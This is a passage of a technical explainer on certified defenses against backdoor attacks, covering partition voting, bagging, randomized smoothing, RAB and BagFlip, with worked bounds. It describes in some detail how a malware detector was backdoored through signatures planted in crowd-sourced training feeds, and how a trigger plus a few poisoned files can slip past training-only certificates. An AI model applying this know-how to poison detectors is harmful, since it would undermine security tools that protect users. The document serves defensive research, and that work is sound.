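# Certificates against backdoor attacks that cover both poisoned training data and triggered test inputs

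## Backdoor attacks and what a certificate has to promise

In a backdoor attack, the attacker alters some of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the model learns to link a particular pattern, the trigger, with an answer the attacker has chosen. The trained model behaves mostly as it should on ordinary inputs but gives the attacker's answer when an input contains the trigger. The attacker therefore alters data both before training and when the model is in use. In their survey of the field, *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) draw a main distinction between attacks that change only the training data and attacks that also change the test input.

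Many defenses are empirical, such as filters that search for suspicious training examples. These tend to work until someone designs an attack to evade them. A certified defense comes with a proof that, for a given input, no attack up to a stated size can succeed, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. The value of the proof depends on its assumptions about the attacker, and many certificates against poisoned data don't account for the trigger that a backdoor attack also adds to the test input.

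### A signature in the training data

Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) worked out such an attack from beginning to end in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*. The victim is a security company that trains a malware detector. A good detector needs tens to hundreds of millions of labeled program files, so companies take many of them from threat-intelligence platforms, where any user can submit files. The platform runs a pool of antivirus engines over each file and labels it malicious or benign.

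The attacker can't control the labels and doesn't need to. The attacker adds a signature, which is a fixed combination of file features and values, to harmless programs without breaking them, then submits the programs. The antivirus engines correctly label these files benign. The company trains its detector on the feed, and the detector learns to associate the signature with benign files. The attacker then writes malware, adds the same signature and releases it. The detector on the customer's machine finds the signature and lets the file run.

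To choose the signature, Severi and colleagues used SHAP, a method that splits a model's prediction into contributions from individual features, to find the features that most influence the detector. They either looked for regions where the detector has little confidence either way or picked features that already push it strongly toward "benign". In both cases they took the values from real files in the training data, so that the signature would not look absurd. They built a tool that plants signatures in Windows programs, and used similar methods for Android apps and PDF files.

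They also defined the attacker's goal by comparing the backdoored detector with one trained on clean data. The two should agree on ordinary files. The clean detector should still classify malware with the signature correctly, but the backdoored detector should classify it as benign. The requirement on the clean detector ensures that the backdoor causes the misclassification. Much of the argument over certificates is about whether a defender may assume that this requirement holds.

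### Two promises

A certificate has to cover the whole path from training data to prediction. *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni, 2022), a defense that combines small random training samples with randomly flipped features, therefore treats training and prediction as one function A(D, x). This function trains a model on a set D of n labeled examples and returns the model's label for a test input x. A backdoor attacker replaces D with D' and x with x'.

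Two numbers limit what the attacker may do. The poisoning budget r is the number of training examples that may differ between D and D'. The trigger size s is the number of features the attacker may change in each poisoned example and in the test input. In the malware attack, r counts the planted programs and s counts the file features in the signature. Zhang and colleagues use the same limit s in training and at test time, and point out that a defender who expects different changes at the two stages can take the union of both. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses separate limits, with one distance for training sets and another for inputs.

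With that in place, the joint promise is short:

A(D', x') = A(D, x) for every allowed D' and every allowed x'.

Both the training data and the test input change between the left side and the right. For the detector, this means that if a model trained on the clean feed would have caught the plain malware, then a model trained on the poisoned feed still catches the malware with the signature. An operator would naturally take "certified against backdoors" to mean this.

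The weaker promise looks almost the same:

A(D', x') = A(D, x') for every allowed D'.

Here the triggered input appears on both sides, so the equation guarantees only that poisoning did not alter the prediction on the input that arrived. Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020) chose this goal in *RAB*, which they presented as the first certification against backdoor attacks. They reasoned that if the prediction on the triggered input doesn't depend on whether the training data contained the pattern, the attacker has gained nothing by planting it. They also prove a more general theorem in which the test input may change too, but the backdoor guarantee they derive from it compares predictions on the same triggered input under two training sets.

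The weaker promise can hold even when malware evades the detector. Suppose a detector trained on clean data correctly flags a piece of malware x, but the signature consists of features so typical of legitimate software that adding it changes the clean detector's prediction. Then A(D, x) is "malicious" and A(D, x') is "benign". Now suppose the attacker also poisons the training data, and A(D', x') is "benign" too. The weaker promise holds because A(D', x') matches A(D, x'), but the joint promise fails because A(D', x') differs from A(D, x).

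A defender who has the weaker promise for every allowed x' needs one more guarantee to get the joint promise, namely that a model trained on clean data withstands the trigger, or A(D, x') = A(D, x). The joint promise requires this because the attacker may leave the training data alone, which is the case D' = D. Adding it to the weaker promise is also enough, since A(D', x') = A(D, x') = A(D, x). The literature has used "backdoor robustness" for both promises, and the 2026 paper on differential privacy lists several earlier definitions that do not capture joint changes to training and test data.

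Nobody can check either equation by trying all the possibilities. With n = 1,000 and r = 10, Zhang and colleagues put the number of possible poisoned training sets above 10^30. A certificate therefore has to prove a bound on the worst case, one test input at a time. The certified radius at an input is the largest attack size for which the proof holds, usually the largest r for a fixed s. Certified accuracy at r is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. If a detector classifies 900 of 1,000 files correctly, and 600 of those have a certified radius of at least 50, its normal accuracy is 90% and its certified accuracy at r = 50 is 60%.

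The defender has the suspect training set and never sees the clean one. The proof still holds because the number of examples in which two sets differ is the same in both directions. A radius computed on the suspect data therefore covers the clean data too, provided the attacker's changes stayed within that radius. Zhang and colleagues treat the two directions as equivalent and reason from the clean set.

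### Partition voting and bagging

The simplest certificates against poisoned training data come from voting. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training set into m partitions with a hash function, a fixed rule that assigns each example to a partition based only on that example's content. Poisoning one example therefore cannot move any other example to a different partition. For images, they added up the pixel values and took the remainder after dividing by m. They then trained one model on each partition, sorting the examples and fixing the random seeds to make training repeatable, and combined the m models' predictions by vote.

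Adding or deleting one training example changes one partition, so it changes one model and at most one vote. Suppose 100 models vote on a file, 70 for "malicious" and 30 for "benign". The attacker does best by moving votes from the winner to the runner-up, and each moved vote narrows the lead by two. After 19 such changes the count is 51 to 49 and the answer is still "malicious". After 20 the vote is tied, and Levine and Feizi break ties in favor of the class with the lower number, so 20 changes are harmless only if "malicious" has the lower number. In general, the radius is half the lead, rounded down, after subtracting one vote from the lead if the runner-up would win a tie.

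The number of examples a certificate covers depends on whether the attacker adds or alters them. A planted file is one addition and can change only one vote, so the certificate covers 19 planted files. Altering an existing example amounts to deleting the old version and adding a new one, which may land in another partition. Each alteration can then change two votes, so the same 70 to 30 result covers only nine altered examples. Radii from different methods can be compared only after checking which kind of change each one counts.

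On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could certify at least half the test images against more than 500 additions or deletions. For the same share of test images, the number fell to nine on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small color photographs, and to 20 on a set of German traffic signs. With more partitions, each poisoned example affects a smaller share of the vote, but each model also learns from less data, and on a hard task that soon becomes too little. Training many models need not take longer than training one if each is smaller. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) shrank the individual models as their number grew. On a reduced-resolution version of the ImageNet photographs, they trained 16 such models in 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-width model, though predictions took longer.

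Bagging reaches a similar result through random sampling instead of a fixed rule. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, train N models, each on k examples drawn at random with replacement, and take a vote. If r of the n training examples are poisoned, a sample contains none of them with probability (1 - r/n)^k. For MNIST, which has n = 60,000 training images, setting k = 100 and r = 100 leaves about 85% of the samples free of poisoned images.

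Write p1 for the probability that a model trained on a random sample gives the leading label, and p2 for the runner-up. When the attacker alters existing examples, the condition that Jia and colleagues derive comes down, apart from a tiny rounding term, to

1 - (1 - r/n)^k < (p1 - p2)/2.

The left side is the share of samples that contain poison, and it must stay below half the lead. This is the same condition as for the vote count, with probabilities in place of votes. At r = 100 in the MNIST setting, about 15% of the samples contain poison, so the lead must exceed 31 percentage points. Most test images have a much larger lead, and Jia and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 91.1%. No lead can exceed 100 points, so no certificate is possible once half the samples contain poison, which happens just past r = 414 in these settings. A smaller k would raise this limit on r but lower the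 accuracy of each model.

Later work tightens the bound that voting gives on the effect of poisoned training data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends partition voting by reusing each example in several models according to a fixed scheme. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, replace the random draws of bagging with draws determined by a hash function, which controls how many models any one example can influence. They also compute how many predictions a single poisoning attack can change at once, which is more realistic than assuming the attacker can use the whole poisoning budget on each test input. None of these methods limits what a change to the test input can do.

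### The trigger reaches every model

In the earlier example of 100 models and a 70 to 30 vote, the proof works because 19 planted files can affect at most 19 models. But all 100 models receive the same test file, so adding the signature to it can in principle change every vote at once. The vote count on the original file x therefore puts no limit on the count for x', even when the attacker has poisoned no training data. Raising m does not help, because splitting the training data does not split the test input. Bagging has the same problem, since the 85% of models trained without any poisoned images still receive the trigger at test time.

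Levine and Feizi prove their theorem for a fixed input, and Jia and colleagues note that backdoor attacks, unlike the attacks they certify against, also alter the test input. Leaving out triggered inputs is therefore not an error in either proof. Wang and Feizi think these aggregation methods also protect against backdoor attacks, on the assumption that the trigger would not succeed without poisoned training data.

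Partitioning the training data can help against a backdoor. Suppose the attacker's 15 planted files land in 15 different partitions, and the 15 models trained on them fully learn the signature. The other 85 models were trained without it. If the signature doesn't affect their predictions, they still vote "malicious", and the ensemble detects the malware by 85 votes to 15. A single model trained on all the data might well have learned the backdoor from the same 15 files.

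The certificate also remains valid if the defender computes it on the input that actually arrives. Suppose the models vote 80 to 20 for "benign" on a file with a signature in it. By the same counting as before, 29 or fewer additions or deletions in the training data cannot have caused that result. Either the attacker poisoned more than that, or a clean ensemble would also have passed the file. The second case is an ordinary test-time attack, in which someone modifies an input to fool a model whose training data was sound. The training-only certificate is meant only to isolate the effect of poisoning, and researchers have studied test-time attacks for longer and have separate defenses for them.

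That is enough to determine whether a data supplier within the assumed budget can be to blame for a particular decision. It is also enough for a defender who has independent reason to think the trigger would not affect a clean model's predictions. This may be true of an arbitrary pattern of a few pixels in the corner of a photograph, although small, arbitrary-looking changes have fooled clean image classifiers often enough that it is worth checking.

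For the malware detector, the assumption looks much weaker. Severi and colleagues did list it among the attacker's goals, but a defense shouldn't depend on what the attacker aims for. One of their strategies picks features that already push the classifier toward "benign", and a signature made of such features will shift even a clean detector's output at least somewhat in that direction. They also note that test-time evasion has worked against commercial malware classifiers without any poisoning. A proof that the training data didn't cause the error is of little use to an operator whose detector has just let malware through.

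A subtler attack combines a trigger and poisoned data when the trigger alone would fail. Suppose that models trained on clean data vote 90 to 10 for "malicious" on a file without the signature, which gives a certified radius of at least 39. Adding the signature changes 35 votes, so the result is 55 to 45, still "malicious". This satisfies Wang and Feizi's assumption that the trigger fails without poisoning. The attacker then plants six files, one in each of six partitions whose models were still voting "malicious", and the vote becomes 49 to 51. Six planted files are enough despite the radius of 39, because that radius applies only to the file without the signature. A defender who recomputed the certificate on the received file would find a radius of at most one and know not to rely on the answer. But papers on training-only certificates report certified accuracy on ordinary test files, which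 does not reveal this vulnerability.

Joint certificates are meant to close this gap, but they do so only for small triggers. According to *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020), some backdoors act like universal adversarial perturbations, which are fixed small changes that fool a model on almost any input. Certified robustness to small input changes stops these backdoors, but not those triggered by a physical object or a meaningful property of the scene. The paper also gives an example where stability is undesirable, since a horizontal line across the top of a handwritten "1" is a small change that should change the model's answer.

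### Randomized smoothing

Many of the joint certificates use randomized smoothing to cover changes in the test input. In its original form, which did not address poisoning, the method adds fresh random noise to each of many copies of the input and returns the label that a trained classifier gives most often.

The noise helps because it makes nearby inputs hard to tell apart. If x' differs only slightly from x, the noisy copies of the two inputs largely overlap. The classifier gives a noisy copy the same label whichever input it came from, so if it labels 95% of the copies of x "malicious", it can't label nearly all the copies of x' "benign".

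When the noise is Gaussian with scale sigma, this reasoning gives a formula. With p1 and p2 as the probabilities of the leading label and the runner-up over the noise, the majority label stays the same for every change whose Euclidean length is below

(sigma/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p1) - Φ⁻¹(p2)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For sigma = 0.5, p1 = 0.95 and p2 = 0.05, the radius is about 0.82. More noise gives a larger radius for the same probabilities, but it also makes the inputs harder to classify, so the probabilities fall. Everyone who uses smoothing has to live with that exchange.

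Smoothing can be extended from test inputs to backdoors by treating the training set as another input. Since A(D, x) takes both, one can randomize both, train a model on the randomized training set, apply it to the randomized test input, and repeat. The smoothed prediction is the majority label over many repetitions. Bagging fits this description, with random sampling of the training set as the only noise and the test input unchanged. Smoothing a training set takes more compute than smoothing a test input because each noisy copy requires another round of training, not just another prediction.

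Weber and colleagues also show that, whatever noise is used, no certificate of this kind is possible if the randomized versions of the clean data and the attacked data never coincide, because one could tell from a single observation which of the two it came from. For example, noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 can never certify a shift larger than 1.

### The worst case consistent with the vote

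For other kinds of noise, the certificate uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma to turn a probability measured on clean data into a guarantee about attacked data. The lemma comes from statistical testing, where a statistician sees one outcome and has to decide which of two distributions produced it. It shows that the best procedure ranks outcomes by their likelihood ratio, the probability under one distribution divided by the probability under the other.

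A certificate uses the ranking to find the worst case for the defender. The trained models are too complicated to analyze, so the proof uses only one fact about them, which is how often they give the right answer on randomized clean data. It then assumes the worst classifier consistent with that fact. This classifier makes its few permitted mistakes on outcomes that are rare under clean data and common under attacked data.

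Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with four possible outcomes. In practice, each outcome would be a complete randomized training set and a randomized test input.

| Outcome | Probability, clean data | Probability, attacked data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 |
| o1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| o2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| o4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

Suppose the smoothed classifier gives the right label with probability 0.95 on clean data. The worst classifier with that probability assigns its correct answers from the top of the table downward. Its correct answers on o3 account for 0.4 of the 0.95 but contribute only 0.1 under attack. Those on o1 and o2 account for another 0.5 and contribute 0.5. The remaining 0.05 goes to o4, which is four times as likely under attack, so it contributes 0.2. The worst classifier therefore gives the right label under attack with probability 0.1 + 0.5 +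 0.2 = 0.8.

With two classes, any probability above 0.5 keeps the majority, so the prediction is safe against this attack. Calculating from the error rate gives the same result, since a 5% error rate concentrated entirely on o4 becomes 20% under attack. At a clean probability of 0.8, the worst case falls to exactly 0.5 and the certificate fails, even though the classifier is right four times out of five without an attack.

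The bound is tight because some classifier with a clean success rate of 0.95 would fall to 0.8. A defender who wants a better guarantee must know more about the classifier than its success rate. Jia and colleagues prove the corresponding result for bagging, where no larger radius can be certified without assumptions about how the models learn. Trained networks are presumably far from the worst case, so a prediction may well survive attacks much larger than its certified radius, although the proof can't guarantee it.

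### What a finite number of models can show

The 0.95 in the example is a probability over all possible random draws, and nobody knows it exactly. The defender trains N models on N random draws and counts their votes. If v of the N models vote for the leading label, the count behaves like v heads in N tosses of a biased coin. The Clopper-Pearson method, a standard way to bound the bias of such a coin, then gives a lower limit on the true probability. For an allowed error rate α, this limit is the α-quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters v and N - v + 1.

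Zhang and colleagues use N = 1,000 models and a confidence level of 0.999. If 950 of the 1,000 votes agree, the lower limit is about 0.925. In the four-outcome example, this sampling uncertainty alone would reduce the worst case from 0.8 to 0.7. Even a unanimous vote does not prove a probability of 1. The lower limit is 0.993 with 1,000 unanimous votes and 0.933 with 100.

Training 1,000 new models for each test input would be impractical, so defenders reuse the same models for all of them. The certificates are then not independent of one another, and the defender has to allow for the chance that at least one is wrong. Jia and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, dividing the allowed error rate by the number of test inputs and again by the number of classes. For the 10,000 test images and ten classes of MNIST, an overall error rate of 0.001 becomes one in a hundred million per bound.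 The effect on the certificates is fairly small, since the lower bound for a unanimous vote of 1,000 models drops only from 0.993 to about 0.982.

The procedure of Jia and colleagues abstains when the lower limit for the leading label does not exceed the upper limit for the runner-up, and the input then counts as a failure in certified accuracy. Certificates from random sampling always carry a small stated probability of being wrong. Partition voting avoids this and does not need these limits, because its m models are the entire ensemble and the vote count is exact.

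## Adding noise to every training example and to the test input

In 2020, two groups extended randomized smoothing to the training data. One group replaced random features with other values, and the other added Gaussian noise. In both methods, all the attacker's changes count toward one total, and the defender can certify only a small total.

### Replacing features at random

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, start by joining the features of all n training examples, their n labels and the features of the test input into one long vector. Training a model and applying it to the test input is then a single function of this vector, and a backdoor attack is a change to some of its entries. The analysis treats every entry the same way, whether it is a pixel in a training image, a label or a pixel in the test image.

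The defender then randomizes the vector. Each entry keeps its value with probability q and otherwise takes one of its other possible values, all equally likely. The prediction is the majority label over N rounds, each with new noise and a newly trained model.

The vote count gives a lower bound on the probability of that label, and the Neyman-Pearson ranking turns the bound into a certified radius R. The prediction stays the same under any attack that changes at most R entries of the vector. The certificate is joint because those entries can belong to the training data, the test input, or both. It also covers changed labels.

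Wang and colleagues tested the method on a very small problem, distinguishing the digits 1 and 7 in MNIST. They turned every pixel black or white and picked 100 images at random for training and 1,000 for testing. With q = 0.9, they trained 10,000 two-layer neural networks. At a confidence level of 99.9%, they certified 36% of the test images against an attacker who changes at most two entries in total.

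The certificate covers changes to only two of the 79,284 entries in this experiment's vector (78,400 training pixels, 100 labels and 784 test pixels). The smallest possible backdoor attack reaches that limit by changing one pixel in one training image and the same pixel in the test image. If the attacker also changes the training image's label, as many backdoor attackers do, the total is three and the certificate no longer applies.

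The 36% is also low for a task with only two classes. A program that always answered "1" would be right about half the time, and no attack could change its answer.

Every entry in this experiment has only two possible values, so we can calculate why the radius stops at two. Suppose the attacker changes two entries. With q = 0.9, the noise flips both entries in the clean data with probability 0.01, which gives them the same values as the attack would. If the attacker has already changed them, the noise leaves both alone with probability 0.81. An error that the models make only when the two entries have these values is therefore 81 times as common under attack. In the worst case, all of the classifier's errors are of this kind, so the defender has to show that the error rate on clean data is below 0.5/81, or about 0.62%.

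Each further entry multiplies the ratio by nine, so certifying three entries requires an error rate below 0.5/729, or 0.0686%. Even if all 10,000 models agree, the vote shows only that the error rate is below 0.0691%. This experiment therefore could not certify a radius of three, however well the networks learned.

More noise would raise this limit. With q = 0.8, the same calculation allows up to six changed entries when 10,000 models agree. But the noise would then replace a fifth of all pixels and labels, and the models would agree less often. Even at q = 0.9, the noise replaces about 7,900 entries in each round to protect against changes to two entries.

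Wang and colleagues concluded that smoothing can certify against backdoors in theory, but that the existing methods had "limited effectiveness" and the problem needed new theory and techniques. Three of the four researchers, Cao, Jia and Gong, published their bagging certificate later the same year. They reported that bagging was more efficient than existing certified defenses and gave much better guarantees. However, it protects only the training data.

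### RAB and Gaussian noise

In RAB, Weber and colleagues use Gaussian noise, so their certificate accounts for the size of each change to a pixel. It can therefore cover an attack that alters many pixels, if each alteration is faint. Feature flipping, by contrast, counts a slightly brighter pixel and a pixel that turns from black to white as one change each. Weber and colleagues describe the feature-flipping paper as a technical report without any evaluation or analysis, which is a little unfair given its experiment with 10,000 networks.

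The defender starts with the training set as received, including the triggers. For each of N models, the defender adds fresh Gaussian noise of scale sigma to every feature of every training example, but not to the labels, and trains on the result.

A model trained this way has seen only noisy images, so it does poorly on a clean test image. Drawing new random noise for each test image would fix the mismatch, but Weber and colleagues say it would weaken the bound. They instead hash the trained model's file, which gives a number that depends only on the file's content, and use that number as the seed for one noise pattern. They store this pattern with the model and add it to every test input. Because the model determines the pattern, adding it is part of how the model makes predictions, so the proof still applies.

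On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, this step raised certified accuracy at small radii from around 20% to around 80%.

Write δ₁, ..., δₙ for the changes that the attacker makes to the n training examples, most of which may be zero, and ‖δ‖ for the Euclidean length of a change. As before, p1 and p2 are the probabilities of the leading label and the runner-up. RAB guarantees the prediction if

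√(‖δ₁‖² + ... + ‖δₙ‖²) < (sigma/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p1) - Φ⁻¹(p2)).

If the attacker adds the same trigger δ to r examples, the left side becomes √r × ‖δ‖, so the largest ‖δ‖ the defender can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√r. The formula limits only the total change, and *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using $f$-Divergences* (2026) points out that an attacker in RAB's setting may spread the changes over all the training examples.

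The left side does not include the change to the test input, so this is the weaker guarantee, which covers only changes to the training data. Zhang and colleagues count RAB as a defense against backdoor attacks in their BagFlip paper, and it is one by RAB's own definition. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* counts feature flipping among the joint certificates but lists RAB among three works whose notion of backdoor robustness does not capture joint changes, which agrees with the formula.

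RAB's guarantee also assumes that the two training sets being compared differ only in their features, not their labels. If an attacker put a trigger on 50 images of stop signs and relabeled them as speed limits, the theorem would compare the resulting models with models trained on 50 clean images of stop signs still labeled as speed limits. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who flips labels may still do damage, and they leave a defense against both kinds of change to future work.

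They tested RAB on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. They started from pretrained networks and continued training on a small part of each dataset, 0.1% for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1% for ImageNette. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, that is only 60 and 50 images. They trained 1,000 models for each of these two datasets and 200 for ImageNette, with sigma = 0.5 on MNIST and 0.2 on the other two. The results for a trigger of one pixel were:

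| Dataset | Normal accuracy, ordinary training | Normal accuracy, RAB | Correct on triggered images, RAB | Certified accuracy, RAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.7% | 92.6% | 41.2% | 23.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.9% | 56.7% | 42.9% | 24.5% |
| ImageNette | 93.0% | 91.6% | 38.6% | 15.9% |

The last two columns count only triggered images on which the attack had fooled an ordinarily trained model, so ordinary training would score zero in both. The certified figures therefore aren't directly comparable with certified accuracy over a whole test set. A four-pixel trigger and a faint pattern over the whole image gave similar results on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On ImageNette, the faint pattern was harder to certify against, with a certified figure of 9.2%.

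RAB reduces normal accuracy only slightly, and in practice it resists attacks more often than its proofs guarantee. Some filters without proofs did better on particular datasets. On MNIST, a method that clusters the network's internal activations to find suspicious training images got 64.3% of the triggered images right, compared with RAB's 41.2%. On CIFAR-10, RAB did better than all three filters in the comparison.

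However, the triggers in these experiments were very faint, each with a Euclidean length of 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the one-pixel trigger changes its pixel by about 25 of the 255 steps between black and white. A pattern of the same length spread evenly over a whole MNIST digit changes each pixel by less than one step.

Nearest-neighbor classifiers label an input by a vote among the most similar training examples. For these classifiers, Weber and colleagues can compute the smoothed probabilities exactly, without training or sampling any models. The resulting certified accuracy on successful attacks was 33% to 42% on a set of emails with 57 features each, but below 2% on MNIST.

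### How the noise budget runs out

Gaussian noise can also give a joint certificate if the defender adds independent noise to the test input as well. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the Gaussian radius without any assumption about the function being smoothed, so that function can be the whole process of training and prediction. The general theorem in RAB also yields this joint certificate.

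With the same sigma everywhere, and with every label other than the leading one taking at most 1 - p1 of the votes together, the joint promise holds if

√(‖δ₁‖² + ... + ‖δₙ‖² + ‖x' - x‖²) < sigma × Φ⁻¹(p1).

The left side now also includes a term for the test input. The squared changes to the training examples and the test input are added together, so a single limit covers the whole attack.

Suppose an attacker adds a white square, 3 pixels by 3, to a black part of a grayscale image. Each of the nine pixels changes by 1, so the change has length √9 = 3. Adding the square to 100 training images and one test image makes a total change of length √(101 × 9), or about 30.

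The largest possible value of the right side depends on how many models the defender trains. If all 1,000 models agree, the lower limit on p1 is 0.993 at 99.9% confidence. Φ⁻¹(0.993) is about 2.46, so the budget is at most 2.46 sigma. With the Bonferroni correction for all 10,000 MNIST test images, this maximum falls to about 2.1 sigma. To cover the white squares, sigma would have to be above 12, on a scale where black and white differ by 1, and that much noise would leave hardly any of the image content intact.

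At the sigma of 0.5 that Weber and colleagues used for MNIST, the budget is at most 1.23. One full-contrast white square in a single image already exceeds it. So does a single pixel that turns from black to white in one training image and again in the test image, with a total length of 1.41. What the budget can cover is a trigger that is faint, and it has to be fainter the more training images carry it:

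| Poisoned training images (r) | Longest trigger | Change per pixel in a 3 by 3 square, out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 74 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 31 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 3 |

These figures are best cases, in which all 1,000 models agree. They also explain why RAB could certify anything in its experiments. A budget of 1.23 covers about 150 triggers of length 0.1, more than enough for all 60 MNIST training images.

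Training more models increases the certified radius only slowly. Full agreement among 10,000 models raises it to 3.2 sigma, and among a million models to about 4.35 sigma. A thousand times the computation less than doubles the radius. Weber and colleagues saw this ceiling in their results, where certified accuracy declines gradually as the radius grows and then drops suddenly to zero. They also found that more noise lowers certified accuracy at small radii and raises it at large ones. Training with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one example can influence a model, brought no significant improvement.

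A better proof could not enlarge the Gaussian radius either, since Cohen and colleagues showed that it is the largest that can be proved from the label probabilities alone. When they smoothed only the test input, with no poisoned data to guard against, they certified 12% of images on the full ImageNet task at a radius of 3, and normal accuracy was 44%. In the joint certificate, the same radius would have to cover the training set too.

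The number of features does not appear in the formula, and the proof by Cohen and colleagues explains why. For a given change, the worst classifier has a flat boundary between the two labels, perpendicular to the change. Only the part of the noise along the direction of the change can move a noisy copy across this boundary, and that part has scale sigma in any number of dimensions.

The models must still work despite the noise in all the other directions. Together, 100 training digits and one test digit have 79,184 pixels, so a typical noise vector has length sigma × √79,184, or about 281 sigma. The largest change that the defender can certify with 1,000 models is less than a hundredth as long.

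In a single image, a higher resolution largely makes up for this. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise before their content becomes unrecognizable. If an image has four times as many pixels along each side, a trigger that covers the same area has 16 times as many pixels, and its ℓ2 norm is four times as large. But averaging each block of 16 pixels reduces the noise to a quarter, so the defender can add four times as much of it, which roughly offsets the trigger's larger norm.

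If the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, r grows with n as training images are added, so the total length of the attack grows with √n while the budget stays at 2.46 sigma. White squares in 1% of the 60,000 MNIST training images and in one test image have a total length of about 74, so the defender would need a sigma of about 30. A learner can average out some of the noise over many examples of the same digit, so a larger training set may well tolerate more noise, but probably not a sigma of 30.

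The defender could also add more noise to the training data than to the test input, and would then divide each change by the sigma of the noise added to it. The poisoned images would count less toward the total change, but the change to the test image would count as much as before. With 1,000 models, the white square in the test image alone requires a sigma above 1.2, which is more than the full difference between black and white, and the model has to recognize the digit from that one noisy image.

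## How BagFlip combines small training samples with flipped features

When a defender adds noise to the whole training set, every poisoned example counts toward the small total amount of poisoning that the certificate can cover. BagFlip avoids this by training each model on a small random sample of the training set. An attacker may have poisoned hundreds of examples, but a sample of 100 usually contains only a few of them. The noise then has to mask only those few and the trigger in the test input.

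Zhang and colleagues repeat the following round N times:

1. Draw k of the n training examples at random, with replacement.
2. Apply the feature-flipping noise of Wang and colleagues to those k examples and to the test input, so that each feature keeps its value with probability q.
3. If the attacker may also change labels, randomize the labels of the k examples in the same way.
4. Train a model on the noisy sample and apply it to the noisy test input.

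BagFlip predicts the label that most of the N models give. Step 4 can use any learning algorithm. BagFlip draws new noise for the test input in every round, whereas RAB stores one fixed pattern with each model. With q = 1 there is no noise, and BagFlip is the same as bagging.

BagFlip requires each feature to have a limited set of possible values, so Zhang and colleagues reduced the MNIST pixels to black or white and the color values in CIFAR-10 to four levels. The certificate still applies to the original images, because an attacker who changes s of the original values changes at most s of the reduced ones.

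Suppose an attacker changes one pixel in 600 of the 60,000 MNIST training images and one pixel in the test image. Noise over the whole training set would have to hide 601 changed pixels. A sample of k = 100 images contains one poisoned image on average. In 37% of samples there are none, so only the test image has a changed pixel. Another 37% contain one poisoned image, which makes two changed pixels in total.

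Bagging alone gives no certificate here. Every model classifies the test image with the trigger in it, and even without a trigger, 63% of the samples contain a poisoned image, when bagging can tolerate less than half. Flipping helps with both problems because, with q = 0.8, the noise turns a changed pixel back to its original color one time in five, so the attacker doesn't fully control the models trained on a poisoned image. For a task with two classes, the calculation explained below guarantees the prediction against this attack if the leading label has a probability above 95.6%. Against the trigger in the test image alone, a probability above 87.5% is enough.

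### The attacks it covers

In the simplest version, the attacker may change up to s features in each of r training examples and in the test input, but cannot change the labels. This fits the malware attack, where the antivirus engines label the planted files correctly. The malware attacker submits new files instead of altering old ones, but the certificate still applies if we compare the poisoned feed with one containing the same programs without the signature.

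The bound s limits only the number of changes, so the certificate also covers an attacker who picks different features in every poisoned example or gives them different values.

Another version also lets the attacker change labels, and each changed label counts as one of the s changes. With s = 1, the attacker may change either one pixel or the label of a training image, but not both. Many backdoor attackers change both, so a certificate against them needs s = 2 even if the trigger is a single pixel. In the test input, all s changes can be to features. Zhang and colleagues also consider an attacker who changes only labels. This attacker can't add a trigger, so that version gives a training-only certificate.

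If a defender expects one changed feature in each training example but three in the test input, taking the union of the allowed changes means setting s = 3 for both. The proof still holds for the expected attacks because they are a subset of the attacks it covers. However, the certified radius is smaller because the proof must also cover training examples with three changed features.

With the union, the formulas need only one s. The method could probably handle two separate bounds without much trouble, because the calculation brings in the test input and the poisoned examples one at a time. The version with labels already treats them differently, since it counts the label as an extra feature that only the training examples have.

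### How likely an outcome is with and without the attack

The certificate uses the Neyman-Pearson ranking, so it needs the likelihood ratio of every possible outcome. An outcome consists of the positions drawn from the training set, the k noisy examples and the noisy test input. For MNIST with k = 100, the number of possible outcomes has more than 24,000 digits, so listing them all is impossible. But many outcomes have the same ratio, so the calculation can group them.

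Each example has d features, and γ is the probability that the noise changes a feature to one particular other value. If a feature has K other values, then γ = (1 - q)/K. For black-and-white pixels, K = 1, so q = 0.8 gives γ = 0.2.

Take an outcome that differs from the clean data in Δ features. There are (k + 1)d features in total, so Δ of them have changed and the rest have kept their values. The probability of this outcome under clean data is

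(1/n)^k × q^((k + 1)d - Δ) × γ^Δ.

Under attacked data the formula is the same, except that it uses Δ', the number of features in which the outcome differs from the attacked data. Almost everything cancels in the division, and the ratio of the clean probability to the attacked probability is

(γ/q)^t, where t = Δ - Δ'.

When t is negative, the outcome is closer to the clean data than to the attacked data, and the ratio is above 1 because q is larger than γ. Each step in t changes the ratio by a factor of q/γ, which is 4 in the black-and-white pixel example.

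Features that the attacker left alone have no effect on t, because they add the same amount to both distances. For each feature that the attacker changed, there are three possibilities:

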